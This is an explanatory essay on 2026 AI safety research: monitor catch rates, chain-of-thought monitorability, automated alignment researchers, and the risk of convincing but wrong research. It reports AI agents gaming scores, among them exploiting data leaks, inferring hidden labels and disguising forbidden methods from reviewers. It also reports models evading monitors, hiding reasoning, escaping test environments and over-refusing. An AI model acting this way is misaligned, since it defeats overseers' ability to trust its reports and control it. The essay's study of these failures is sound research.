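Calculating a monitor's catch rate requires knowing how many harmful actions it missed. AISI uses a monitor to look for cheating in AISI's own evaluations. It revised the monitor's design several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand. AISI treats the number of cases the monitor detects as a lower bound on the true number.

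Testing a monitor on known harmful actions is reasonable, but the examples people find may be few and may be the easiest to detect. Even if ten known cases are typical, a monitor that catches nine of them could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. The false alarm rate is much easier to estimate because developers have plenty of harmless actions to test the monitor on.

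The monitor isn't always the weaker model. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it is typical to use one frontier AI agent to monitor another. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that such monitors, often built from a developer's own internal models, are now the main way developers oversee the agents they use internally.

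A stronger monitor can follow more complicated work, but developers have less reason to trust it. A monitor built from the same model as the agent may also have the same blind spots, or the same hidden objective. Developers can get some of the benefits of both weak and strong monitors by having a weak model read everything and a strong one review whatever the weak one flags. This setup still misses harmful actions that the weak model can't recognise.

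monika_j and Hobbhahn want independent evaluators to work inside AI companies and test what the companies claim about their monitors. The claims include that monitors cover every place where agents work, that they would detect an agent running without permission, and that people can trust the monitors themselves. A high catch rate is worth little without full coverage. If monitors catch 90% of harmful actions but cover only 80% of the agents' work, the overall rate is 72%, assuming that harm is equally likely everywhere.

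### Reading a model's written reasoning

An action often looks the same whether the intention behind it is good or bad. An agent may delete a log file to free up space or to hide a mistake. If the agent writes out its reasoning first, a monitor may be able to tell which reason applies. This could reduce both false alarms and missed misbehavior, and it would let a weaker model follow work it could not have done itself.

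*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes monitoring a model's chain of thought as a new opportunity for AI safety, but warns that it might be fragile. The paper recommends using this monitoring alongside other methods and asks developers to consider how their decisions would affect monitorability.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes five conditions that must all hold for chain-of-thought monitoring to work. One is that the monitor can catch the harm, which may fail because the monitor is too weak or because it colludes with the model. A good monitor is not enough, because even a perfect one cannot find a relevant thought in the text if the model never wrote it down.

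Training can teach a model to leave such thoughts out. Suppose a developer penalises a model for taking shortcuts, and the penalty accidentally applies to its written reasoning too. The model can then avoid some of the penalty by not mentioning its shortcuts. Suppose it takes 100 shortcuts both before and after the training, but mentions 90 of them before and only 40 after. Judging by the reasoning, shortcuts will appear to have fallen by more than half, and a monitor that relies on it will miss 60 of them instead of 10.

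OpenAI tries to avoid this by not rewarding or punishing what a model writes in its reasoning, but a developer can still grade the reasoning by accident. Grading only the answers may not prevent the problem either. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that the same model writes both the reasoning and the answer, so training it to produce better-looking answers may also change its written reasoning. The paper focuses on rewards that fail to capture what developers want, which can also make the reasoning less informative.

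### Why the reasoning may become less useful

Developers can fix an accidental penalty, but they will find it harder to avoid the changes that OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) describes. The paper, by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, studies how well models can solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what the reasoning contains. The first ability lets a model do more without leaving a record of its reasoning, and the second could let it leave a misleading record.

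Models became better at solving problems without written steps when their basic training made them better at predicting text. Some changes to their internal structure had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase their control over their written reasoning. These are common ways to make models more capable, so the researchers expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through that reasoning.

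They call both measures imperfect, and there is particular reason to doubt the measure of control, because a model that can leave something out of its reasoning when asked may not do so otherwise. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models on tests in which a monitor saw the reasoning but not the final answer. In one test, the monitor had to spot that a hint had influenced the model, and in another, that the model was deliberately answering wrongly. Models with more control were harder to monitor in some cases but not others, depending on the kind of control and the test. The evidence that better models can do more without writing out their reasoning is harder to dismiss, because a monitor can only read what the model writes.

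AISI's results from December 2026 suggest that models' ability to reason without writing out their steps has grown quickly. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the results, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model that AISI had tested could manage only six-minute problems. Another increase by the same factor would bring the figure to more than four hours. These times measure how hard the problems are for people, and a model that can do competition mathematics without written working can't necessarily plan a complicated deception that way.

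Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when AISI told them to, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI didn't measure how often models do this without instructions. When AISI told models to break out of weak simulated test environments, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. Developers therefore can't assume that monitoring actions will make up for less informative reasoning.

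In May, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* used interviews with 25 experts to examine how oversight might get worse. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) now find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for behaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

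Weaker models can do a good deal of oversight today, as long as the strong model's work leaves evidence they can understand. They can read all of that work, catch common misbehaviour and pass difficult cases to better monitors or people. There is much less reason to rely on them to catch a rare, deliberate act by a model that can plan it without writing anything down. Developers can preserve some of the evidence by not grading models on their written reasoning and by rejecting designs that let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. They will find it much harder to give up better pretraining for the same purpose, because it makes models more capable at almost everything.

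## Whether research done by AI can be trusted

Monitors look for misbehaviour, but research can be wrong even when no AI has misbehaved. An agent that honestly tries to make models safer may choose a poor test, misread a result or build on a false assumption. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* treats as plausible the researcher John Wentworth's argument that AI is more likely to lead to disaster through "slop", work that looks good but isn't, than through scheming.

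In 2026, researchers at Anthropic ran two experiments on how well AI agents can do alignment research. The agents did very well, but both experiments used problems with a score that a computer could calculate. Much of the research that people would rely on before releasing a dangerous model has no such score.

### Nine agents and one score

In April, Wen and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem in weak-to-strong supervision. The agents had to find a training method that maximized PGR, the share of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model's ceiling that a method recovers. The strong model had four billion parameters and the weak one had half a billion, and both had to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred.

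Each agent worked in its own closed computing environment, with no access to the correct answers. It came up with a method, trained the strong model and sent the model's predictions to a server, which returned a PGR. The agents posted their findings on a shared forum and could copy each other's code. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or changing how much each training example counted, and let it decide what to do from there.

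The agents reached their PGR of 0.97 in five days, compared with 0.23 for the two researchers, who spent seven days tuning existing methods. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, which cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

The comparison is a little unfair to the human researchers, who were tuning methods from earlier papers. The agents could invent new methods and started with working code for the old ones. They also had more time. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours on the problem, about a seventh of the agents' total. But at $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in its second experiment, their work would have cost about $17,000. The agents cost nearly the same and recovered four times as much of the gap.

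Some of their methods were simple. One trained the strong model on the examples the weak model was most sure about, then trained it more gently on all of them, and reached a PGR of 0.68. Another measured how well each of the weak model's labels fitted the patterns inside the strong model, kept only the half that fitted best, and reached 0.75. The researchers thought people might not have come up with this kind of idea.

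In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers could still understand every method the AI agents produced, and checking one took them far less time than inventing it would have. They expect methods to become harder to understand and check if developers reward agents only for results, since the agents would then have no reason to prefer methods that people can follow. They call this possible outcome "alien science".

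The agents did worse when people told them too much or too little. When given a fixed procedure, they rushed into compute-heavy training runs when a small test would have shown that an idea wouldn't work. When they weren't given different starting points, they all settled on similar ideas, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the people had.

### Did the methods work elsewhere?

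The researchers tested two of the agents' best methods on different tasks, where the model had to judge whether a solution to a mathematics or coding problem was correct. The best method got a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter about twice what people had managed. The other got 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse on code. It relied on the strong model's own first guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

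They also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, and the score improved by half a percentage point, which could easily have been chance. Anthropic describes the method as the agents' most effective, but according to Wen and colleagues it had a PGR of 0.78, so it isn't known whether the 0.97 method would have done better. The tested method corrects the weak model's labels using the strong model's own judgments. On the production data, those judgments carried too little signal to be useful, and the researchers suspect they had elicited them in the wrong way.

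The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. They found accidental patterns in the data that revealed the answers. They trained the same model many times and kept the version that scored best by chance. On coding problems, they ran the code they were supposed to judge, and they worked out some of the hidden labels from changes in their score. When the researchers blocked one trick, the agents found others. Limiting how often the agents could ask for a score stopped this only when the limit was about ten requests over hundreds of hours of work.

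The researchers disqualified the entries they caught, but one of the tricks shows why a good score can be hard to interpret. An agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak model and told the strong model to choose that answer. Shortcuts like this also worked on the harder problems that the researchers had set aside as a test. The scores were real, but somebody had to look at the method to see that they did not come from weak supervision.

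The 0.97 is probably somewhat too high, because the agents could ask for a score as often as they liked, which in effect turned the final test into practice material. The mathematics and coding results are a better guide to how well the method works.

### Ten alignment failures

In August, Chen and colleagues reported a larger experiment with stronger protection against cheating. Their agents, copies of Claude Opus 4.8, tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, reward hacking, revealing private information and sycophancy, which here meant giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

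Four agents first wrote a survey of earlier research. Starting from that survey, five other agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each method was trained for about half an hour on one chip. Before training, the agent had to describe the method in a short paper, which it couldn't change after seeing the result. One monitor checked that the method didn't use test data or copy a stronger model's behaviour, and another checked that the code matched the paper.

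The agents tried to raise their scores on three to five benchmarks at once. The researchers combined the scores so that a method had to improve every one. With three benchmarks, a method that closed 90% of the gap to a perfect score on two and none of it on the third would average 60%, but its combined score would be zero.

The researchers then tested the leading methods in ways the agents hadn't prepared for. They used a hidden benchmark, larger models, and Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI system invents situations that might lead the model to misbehave and another judges the conversation.

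Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on the benchmarks they worked with, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the audits found safer behaviour in almost every case.

Using several benchmarks seems to have been essential. Chen and colleagues had a team of agents optimise a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it reads. The best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two benchmarks the agents hadn't seen, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, the negative figure meaning that the model got worse.

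The researchers also had to anticipate easy ways to make a model look safe. In one week-long run, twelve agents tried to fix ten problems at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. The best method that passed every check scored 21.6 out of 100. Another scored 48, but the researchers rejected it because the model had started to refuse more harmless requests. Excessive refusal was a reason for 69 of the run's 73 rejections. Without a test for this, the agents would have delivered a model that scored much higher on safety but was much less useful.

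One side effect remained. The small models became worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The test used only 200 prompts, so it could reliably detect only falls of more than about 11 to 13 points. That is enough to rule out a collapse in the model's abilities, but not a moderate loss.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance, and eight had tried to disguise a forbidden method from the reviewer. None of the 39 attempts became a reported result. The monitor may have missed some cases, but the agents mostly revealed their intentions in their written reasoning and didn't try very hard to hide them.

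Chen, Wen and Kirchner called the version on Anthropic's blog *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's later title is more cautious and describes the evidence better. It drops "Reliably" and limits the claim to "Well-characterized" failures, which are those that people already know about and can measure.

### The comparison with people

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers. Each researcher had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea. For each of the seven failures the researchers chose, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

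This doesn't show that the agents are better researchers, because they saw a score after every attempt, while the people submitted one version of an idea and never saw how it performed. This mattered a great deal because a method scored zero if it failed to improve even one benchmark or damaged the model's abilities too much. For three of the seven failures, every human idea scored zero. An agent whose method scored zero could fix it and try again.

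The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. If 150 methods were equally good and random variation typically moved each measured score up or down by five points, the highest score would be about 13 points too high on average. The hidden benchmark and the audits show that the agents' methods had real effects, but they don't show how much of the agents' lead over people was luck.

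One of the published comparisons overstates the agents' lead over people. On deception, Anthropic reports that agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%, but the 20% is the average of the proposals from six researchers. Anthropic also says that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which would put that proposal above 60%.

A fairer experiment would let people see their scores and revise their ideas for several days, then test one final method from each side on new benchmarks. The agents might well still be cheaper, at about $4 an hour each. Chen and colleagues see the result as a reason to divide the work, with people choosing or building the benchmarks, agents searching for promising methods, and people refining what the agents find.

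Some agents also received a human idea to start from, which made no difference on average. But all the agents had read the same survey of human research, so this result shows only that they didn't need a person to choose their direction on problems where they could measure progress.

### When convincing research is wrong

In May 2026, between the two experiments, Bowkis and colleagues published an argument about what might happen if companies relied on research like this for more capable models. They start from a plan in which a company has an agent that isn't scheming. The agent and human researchers study how to align the next model and combine their evidence into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely that model is to be safe. If the estimated likelihood is high enough, the company deploys the new model, which then helps assess its successor, with people doing less of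 the work each time.

Sabotage could ruin this plan, and so could failing to find any way to align the next model, although people would then know not to deploy it. Bowkis and colleagues set both problems aside and worry that honest agents could produce research that looks convincing but is wrong, leading people to deploy a dangerous model they believe is safe.

Their argument depends on hard-to-supervise tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and which people misjudge in systematic ways. A task can lack clear criteria and still be easy to supervise. For example, it is hard to define exactly what makes something a picture of a bus, but anyone can check whether a model has found one. It is much harder to judge what an experiment on a small, deliberately flawed model reveals about a far more capable one, and asking more experts doesn't help if they all make the same mistake.

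A safety assessment can't avoid such judgements. Researchers most want to know whether a model will do something disastrous once it has the power to, but they can't safely give it that power and watch. They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and measurements of what happens inside the model, and judge how much these reveal. Even an agent doing the seemingly routine work of searching for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviour to look for and how to interpret an ambiguous conversation.

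Human science has the same weakness, but it usually corrects itself in time. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. An experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905 led them to abandon this idea, which had harmed nobody. But if researchers wrongly conclude that a powerful model is safe, they may learn of the mistake only after deploying the model.

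This premise is probably the most open to dispute. Companies do learn from failures that cause limited harm. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in 2026, and the company changed its training and security afterwards. If models become more capable gradually, a mistaken assumption might cause several small accidents before a large one. But a model might also behave well until it is able to do serious damage, and the earlier experience would be falsely reassuring.

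### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

People make mistakes in alignment research too, so the argument depends on AI mistakes being worse. One reason they would be, according to Bowkis and colleagues, is that developers train AI systems to produce work that people approve of. This training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.

Suppose a batch of AI-written papers contains 80 obvious mistakes and 20 subtle ones. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious mistakes and 10% of the subtle ones, so they find 74 and miss 26. The developer then trains the agents that wrote the papers on the reviewers' verdicts, which removes 90% of the obvious mistakes and 10% of the subtle ones. In the next batch, the reviewers find 9 mistakes and miss 17. The research has improved, but the number of mistakes they find has fallen by 88% and the number they miss by only 35%, so reviewers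 who judge the agents by the mistakes they find will trust them far too much.

AI systems may also make mistakes that a person would never make. An agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model taking the test could read the name and realise it was being tested. A reviewer who notices the name can easily change it. But models can also recognise who wrote a text from very slight clues, so an agent might reveal the test through its writing style, which a reviewer wouldn't think to check.

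Later, the research might rest on arguments that people can't follow at all, perhaps because the arguments use concepts that no person has. Reviewers could then judge the work only by the agent's record on other problems.

There will also be far more research to check, and the agents will increasingly decide how to measure success. People invented PGR and could argue about its faults before agents began to optimise it. If an agent invents a measure with a hidden flaw, every later project that uses the measure inherits the flaw.

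Anthropic's experiments give this argument some support. The agents exploited weaknesses in the scoring that experienced researchers hadn't foreseen, apparently without planning to undermine the research. But the researchers eventually found those tricks because they could read the code and compare the predictions with correct answers. The claim that AI mistakes are harder to spot than human mistakes is plausible but untested, because nobody has yet measured how often experts miss each kind on hard-to-supervise tasks.

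### Ten papers and one assumption

An overall safety assessment can be badly wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that the next model isn't scheming. Together they look reassuring, but they may all depend on the same theory of how AI systems behave.

To put numbers on this, suppose people start with even odds that the model is safe, and each paper taken alone would double those odds. If the papers are independent, people can double the odds ten times, which gives 1,024 to 1. If all ten rest on one shared assumption, so that the other nine add nothing to the first, the odds are only 2 to 1. The papers could also fall into several groups, each with its own assumption:

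| Separate lines of evidence among the ten papers | Odds that the model is safe | Chance that it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 33% |

A company might reasonably deploy a model with a 0.1% chance of being dangerous in some limited way, but deploying one with a 33% chance would be hard to justify. The papers are the same in both cases, and a perfect review of each one would find no error.

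More research of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the ten papers provide independent evidence if their shared assumption is right and no evidence if it is wrong, and the assumption has a 90% chance of being right. The chance that the model is dangerous is then about 5%, nearly all of it because the assumption might be wrong. A thousand more papers built on that assumption would leave the figure at about 5%, while one good paper testing the assumption could change it a great deal.

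AI agents probably share more assumptions than human researchers do. Copies of one model have the same training and blind spots, and agents trained to satisfy the same reviewers will tend to pick up the same biases. Using models from several companies would help a little, though those models learn from much of the same text.

Chen and colleagues found that agents can quickly converge on similar methods. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods used the same published technique. In another test, five agents started from five different human ideas. Within about 20 attempts, their methods were no more varied than those of agents that had all started from one idea, and later nearly all the methods belonged to one family. This is harmless when a benchmark can show that the favoured method works, but in a safety assessment, people might mistake five agents' agreement for five independent opinions.

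Some connections between papers are easy to find, such as when two papers use the same interpretability tool. Others may go unnoticed until something changes. For example, many results might assume that a model can't influence its own training. If a new model learned to do that, all those results would become unreliable at once.

People could give AI research less weight. They would learn from it more slowly, but they would be less likely to deploy a dangerous model by mistake. However, they would have to discount the whole body of work, not just each paper. If they treated AI-written papers as independent and let each one raise the odds by only 10% instead of doubling them, ten papers would move even odds to 2.6 to 1. A hundred papers, which agents could write very quickly, would move them to almost 14,000 to 1.

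### Possible remedies

Training agents on easier tasks and improving scalable oversight could both help, but neither yet solves the problem of connected evidence.

People could also map the evidence to show which results depend on which others. Safety engineers already do this with Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams that let them calculate how doubt about one claim affects the rest. A company could at least use one to avoid counting the same assumption ten times. But the map can only include connections that somebody has thought of.

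Bowkis and colleagues suggest reducing the amount of evidence through "compactification". An agent reads a large body of research and produces a few new studies designed to capture the findings of that research. A second agent reads only the new studies and tries to predict the conclusions of the originals. The accuracy of its predictions indicates how good the new studies are, so developers could use it to train agents at compactification. People could then check a handful of studies thoroughly instead of skimming thousands.

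However, this approach rewards agreement with the original research, even if that research was wrong. If a thousand papers share a mistake, a perfect summary will repeat it. People might find the mistake more easily in five studies than in a thousand, but only if the summary includes the assumption that caused it. Having an agent pick out the most important papers is simpler, but people then have to rely on its judgement of what is important, which is also hard to supervise.

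Besides planting mistakes in papers to test reviewers, researchers could test whether agents combine related evidence correctly by having them forecast groups of connected events. Poor forecasts would be a clear warning. Good forecasts would be harder to interpret, because an agent that forecasts linked election results well has learned from many past elections, and there are no past superintelligences to learn from.

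### From measurable problems to the rest

Anthropic's experiments are consistent with the argument from Bowkis and colleagues. Chen and colleagues cite the argument as a reason for choosing failures that benchmarks can measure, and say their results may not carry over to open-ended research. Anthropic likewise calls the weak-to-strong problem "unusually well-suited to automation". The experiments show that agents can find useful methods quickly and cheaply once people have decided what to measure, but they don't test whether agents can make that decision themselves.

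In the second experiment, people made all the hardest judgements. They chose which failures to study, decided whether each benchmark really measured the failure, and thought of testing for excessive refusal. When Epoch AI gave models more of this kind of responsibility, one of them mistook a fault in its own experiment for a discovery. Raising a PGR from 0.97 to 1, or closing the whole gap on all ten failures, would be almost no evidence of how well an agent makes such judgements.

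Developers can therefore use automated researchers for measurable problems now, as long as people design the tests and keep some of them hidden. Success on those problems is not evidence that agents can write a safety assessment. Until that is shown, people should write the assessment themselves, list the assumptions it depends on and have some of the agents try to refute the most important ones.

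Anthropic has also tried using agents to align a stronger model. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet gone through most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training examples. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet was directly optimizing for the audit that produced these figures, and the audit covered only ten failures. Anthropic's full training has to deal with many others, so the similar scores don't mean that the two models are about equally safe.

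Anthropic hopes to extend automation to the harder problems step by step. If agents find a much better method of weak-to-strong supervision, developers could use it to train the agents themselves on tasks that people judge unreliably, such as planning a research project. This would work only if the method carried over from tasks with known answers to tasks without them, and so far the agents' best method has lost half its PGR when moved from chat to code. Developers could measure that loss because they knew which code was correct, but they might not be able to detect a similar loss in research planning.

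## Which research waits on engineering and operations, and which on ideas

AI agents speed up only the parts of a project that they can do. The gain for the whole project depends on what else it is waiting for, such as compute, permission to use a model, someone to check the results, or a new idea. To look for the bottleneck, a funder or manager can ask which addition would raise a team's output most: another engineer, more compute, better access to models, a manager, or a new idea.

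### Testing for a bottleneck

Suppose a project takes 100 days. Engineering takes 70 of them, and researchers spend the other 30 deciding what to test and interpreting the results. If agents make the engineering ten times faster, it takes 7 days and the project takes 37, so the project runs about 2.7 times as fast. If engineering took only 20 of the 100 days, the project would still take 82 days and run only about 1.2 times as fast.

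If engineering makes up a share s of the project and agents do it k times as fast, the project speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − s + s/k)

| Engineering's share of the project | Speed-up if engineering is 10 times faster | Speed-up if engineering takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The bottleneck can move once a team starts using agents, so a team that was right to hire engineers in January may need something else by June. In the 37-day project, people's 30 days of thinking now make up 81% of the time. Doubling the agents' speed again would save three and a half days, while halving the thinking time would save 15.

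The formula assumes that a project will succeed if people spend enough time on it, which may not be true if it needs a new idea. Suppose a team can try 20 ideas a year, each with a 1% chance of working. It has an 18% chance of succeeding within a year, and a team that works 2.7 times as fast has a 42% chance. But if the whole approach is mistaken, neither team can succeed, and working faster only helps a team find that out sooner.

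Managers can often identify the bottleneck from what piles up. Experiments waiting for chips suggest a shortage of compute, and unchecked results suggest a shortage of reviewers. If agents keep producing high scores that nobody believes, the team probably needs a better test. The best evidence comes from adding an input and seeing what happens, as a few safety programmes have now done.

### Evaluations and monitoring

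Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could do serious harm or help someone else do it. Researchers choose a danger, write tasks that stand in for it and build an environment where the model can attempt them. They give the model good tools so it does its best, then read the transcripts to see why it failed. They must also explain the results to people who can act on them. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* describes a team that turns its findings into evidence for decision-makers in national security, policy and industry.

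Much of this is engineering, which is why Hobbhahn thought developers could start automating it in 2025. Anthropic has since automated a related kind of testing. In February 2026 it set out to build a system that could find ways past its filters for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty. The bounty pays outsiders to find such weaknesses, and hundreds of people had taken part. Anthropic had a technical plan but only moderate confidence in it, and warned that progress on a research problem could be hard to predict.

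*Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that Anthropic met the goal on 6 October, 87 days early. Anthropic compared the system with bounties it had run against its biological-weapons filters between April and September. It set the target and judged the result itself, so this isn't an independent test. But the result suggests that engineering can make a lot of progress once people have agreed on what counts as success.

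Chen and colleagues note that researchers have to adapt safety benchmarks to each model, because the old tasks are too easy for more capable models. An evaluation team therefore can't build its tests once and move on.

Outside evaluators are also limited by how long they have access to a model. Suppose a team has a new model for ten days and spends five connecting it to the tests. Agents that cut the setup to half a day would raise the testing time from 5 days to 9.5. Ten more days of access would raise it to 15, so this team should ask for more access before more engineers.

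People who monitor deployed agents spend much of their time connecting monitors to the systems where agents work, adjusting the monitors, reading alarms and investigating the real ones. In the earlier example, monitors covered 80% of the agents' work and caught 90% of the harmful actions in it, for an overall rate of 72%. Extending coverage to 95% would raise the overall rate to 85.5%, while improving the catch rate to 95% would raise it to only 76%. The company in this example needs engineers who can connect the monitor to its remaining systems, and managers who can get the owners of those systems to agree.

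This could change if models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. If the monitors' catch rate fell to 50%, they would miss half of the harmful actions even with complete coverage. The company would then need a new detection method, which more integration work couldn't provide.

Published measurements would help outsiders see whether a company's research is waiting on engineering and operations or on ideas. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how well people can oversee and intervene in what agents do on a company's systems, how much of the research AI does, and how the company divides its compute.

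### Control research and test models

In a typical control experiment, one team of researchers plays a hostile model while another tries to stop it. They measure how much harm gets through and how much useful work the safeguards still allow. Building realistic settings for these experiments and installing the safeguards in systems people use every day both take a lot of engineering.

Getting known control methods into use may be the larger problem. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano explains why he has gone back to lead the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of alignment. One reader replied by asking which good control techniques anybody was even trying to use, and added that AI models from different companies had caused cybersecurity incidents at roughly similar rates despite very different investments in alignment. The reader overstates the problem, since AI companies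 do monitor their agents. But if good methods are unused, an engineer with the authority to install them would achieve more than another researcher inventing new ones.

Christiano says even people optimistic about control usually expect it to fail at some level of capability. People may eventually be unable to recognise malicious behaviour even when an AI adviser points it out, because they can't tell whether the threat is real or a false alarm. Nobody knows when that will happen. Until then, control research can make good use of engineers, but they can't remove this limit by building more of the same safeguards.

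Deliberately misaligned test models, the "model organisms" that Hubinger recommends, raise a similar problem. After training one, researchers check that it behaves as they intended, and they may then ask another team to find the flaw without saying what to look for. Small models train quickly (in under two hours in Wen and colleagues' weak-to-strong experiments), so agents could probably produce many small test models.

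It is much harder to know whether a planted flaw resembles one that would arise by itself. If researchers plant a thousand flaws with the same training recipe, auditors may learn to recognise the recipe. More varied recipes would help, but researchers also have to work out how ordinary training could produce the flaw. Testing their explanation properly may require a large model and the developer's own training system, which most outside researchers don't have.

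Researchers also need to know whether fixes like those found by Chen and colleagues' agents would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which the paper didn't test. That experiment needs compute and someone willing to use it for this purpose, rather than a major new idea.

### Interpretability changes its aims

Interpretability researchers record the activity inside a model and look for patterns that correspond to concepts or steps of reasoning. They test an explanation by changing the activity and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as they predicted. For years, many of them hoped to identify every part of a model and explain how those parts produce everything it does.

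In 2024 the field seemed short of both people and compute. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) called the field small but growing quite quickly, and advertised open roles. That year Anthropic's researchers thought identifying every feature, or internal concept, in one of their models would take much more compute than training the model had.

Anthropic has since changed the team's priorities to focus on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Researchers have found it difficult to fully explain a model's mechanisms, but they have had more success translating its internal activity into text. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

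The team also has more urgent work to do. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that use the model's internals could recover some of the reasoning missing from the text. After Claude models attacked real computer systems, investigators also wanted to know what had driven the models' decisions.

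The change suggests that the older programme needed better ideas more than extra engineers, though urgency could explain part of it. A team that expected to fully explain a model in ten years might still set that work aside if the company needed a monitor within one year.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) recommend choosing a goal that matters for safety and a "proxy task" that shows whether the research is getting closer to it. A team might try to find a test model's hidden goal, or predict which changes to a prompt will stop unwanted behaviour. They still allow for curiosity-driven research, but want researchers to limit the time they spend on it and then check the result on a proxy task.

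Two leading teams reached the same conclusion, which is decent evidence that attempts to explain models completely were going too slowly, though researchers in such a small field influence each other. The new approach should also suit automated researchers better, because a proxy task gives them something to measure. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a survey of the field, also looks for automated techniques that work on larger models.

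Even a shorter research programme may finish too late. Eighteen months from Anthropic's announcement is June 2028, but the AI Futures Project expects AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. If that forecast is right, even work the team considers medium-term could arrive after people need it.

### Scalable oversight and alignment theory

To test a method of scalable oversight, researchers need questions with known answers, people to act as judges, and models trained to critique or debate. They also need to stop everyone involved from finding the answers another way.

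Wen and colleagues said that a shortage of human researchers had been holding back alignment. They had far more promising directions than people to pursue them, and time spent on well-defined problems left less for vaguer ones that needed human judgement. After their agents did very well at weak-to-strong supervision, they concluded that the bottleneck was moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations.

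The problems the researchers ran into support this. They balanced right and wrong answers at every level of difficulty in the coding test so that a model couldn't guess from difficulty alone. They also collected solutions from many AI models so that no single model's writing style would give the answer away. The agents then sorted the solutions by which model had probably written them and worked out which models were usually right. The researchers ended up using only the chat test for the main search because the agents had found too many shortcuts in the other two.

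Designing an evaluation takes both engineering and ideas. Engineers can close a shortcut once somebody has noticed it, and agents can help look for more. But people still have to decide whether a high score would show the quality they want to measure. That is fairly easy when the evaluation measures a judge's accuracy on known mathematics problems. Nobody has a satisfactory answer when it measures the quality of a safety assessment, so extra engineers could end up building a test that is very hard to game but measures the wrong thing.

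Alignment theory depends much more on ideas. Theorists try to state a problem precisely, propose a solution and look for cases where it would fail. Wehner's forecast put alignment theory last among the areas of research that AI would speed up.

ARC wants to explain why neural networks behave as they do. Christiano gives the example of asking GPT-5.6 to solve randomly generated mathematics problems. Anyone can measure how often it succeeds, but nobody can predict the rate by analysing the model. By contrast, if billiard balls unexpectedly gather on one side of a simulated table, physicists can eventually analyse the motion well enough for their calculations to match what happened.

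ARC would use such explanations to predict how a model will behave in situations its training didn't cover. For instance, an explanation might show that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. Developers could then train the model to improve the predicted behaviour as well as the behaviour they can already see.

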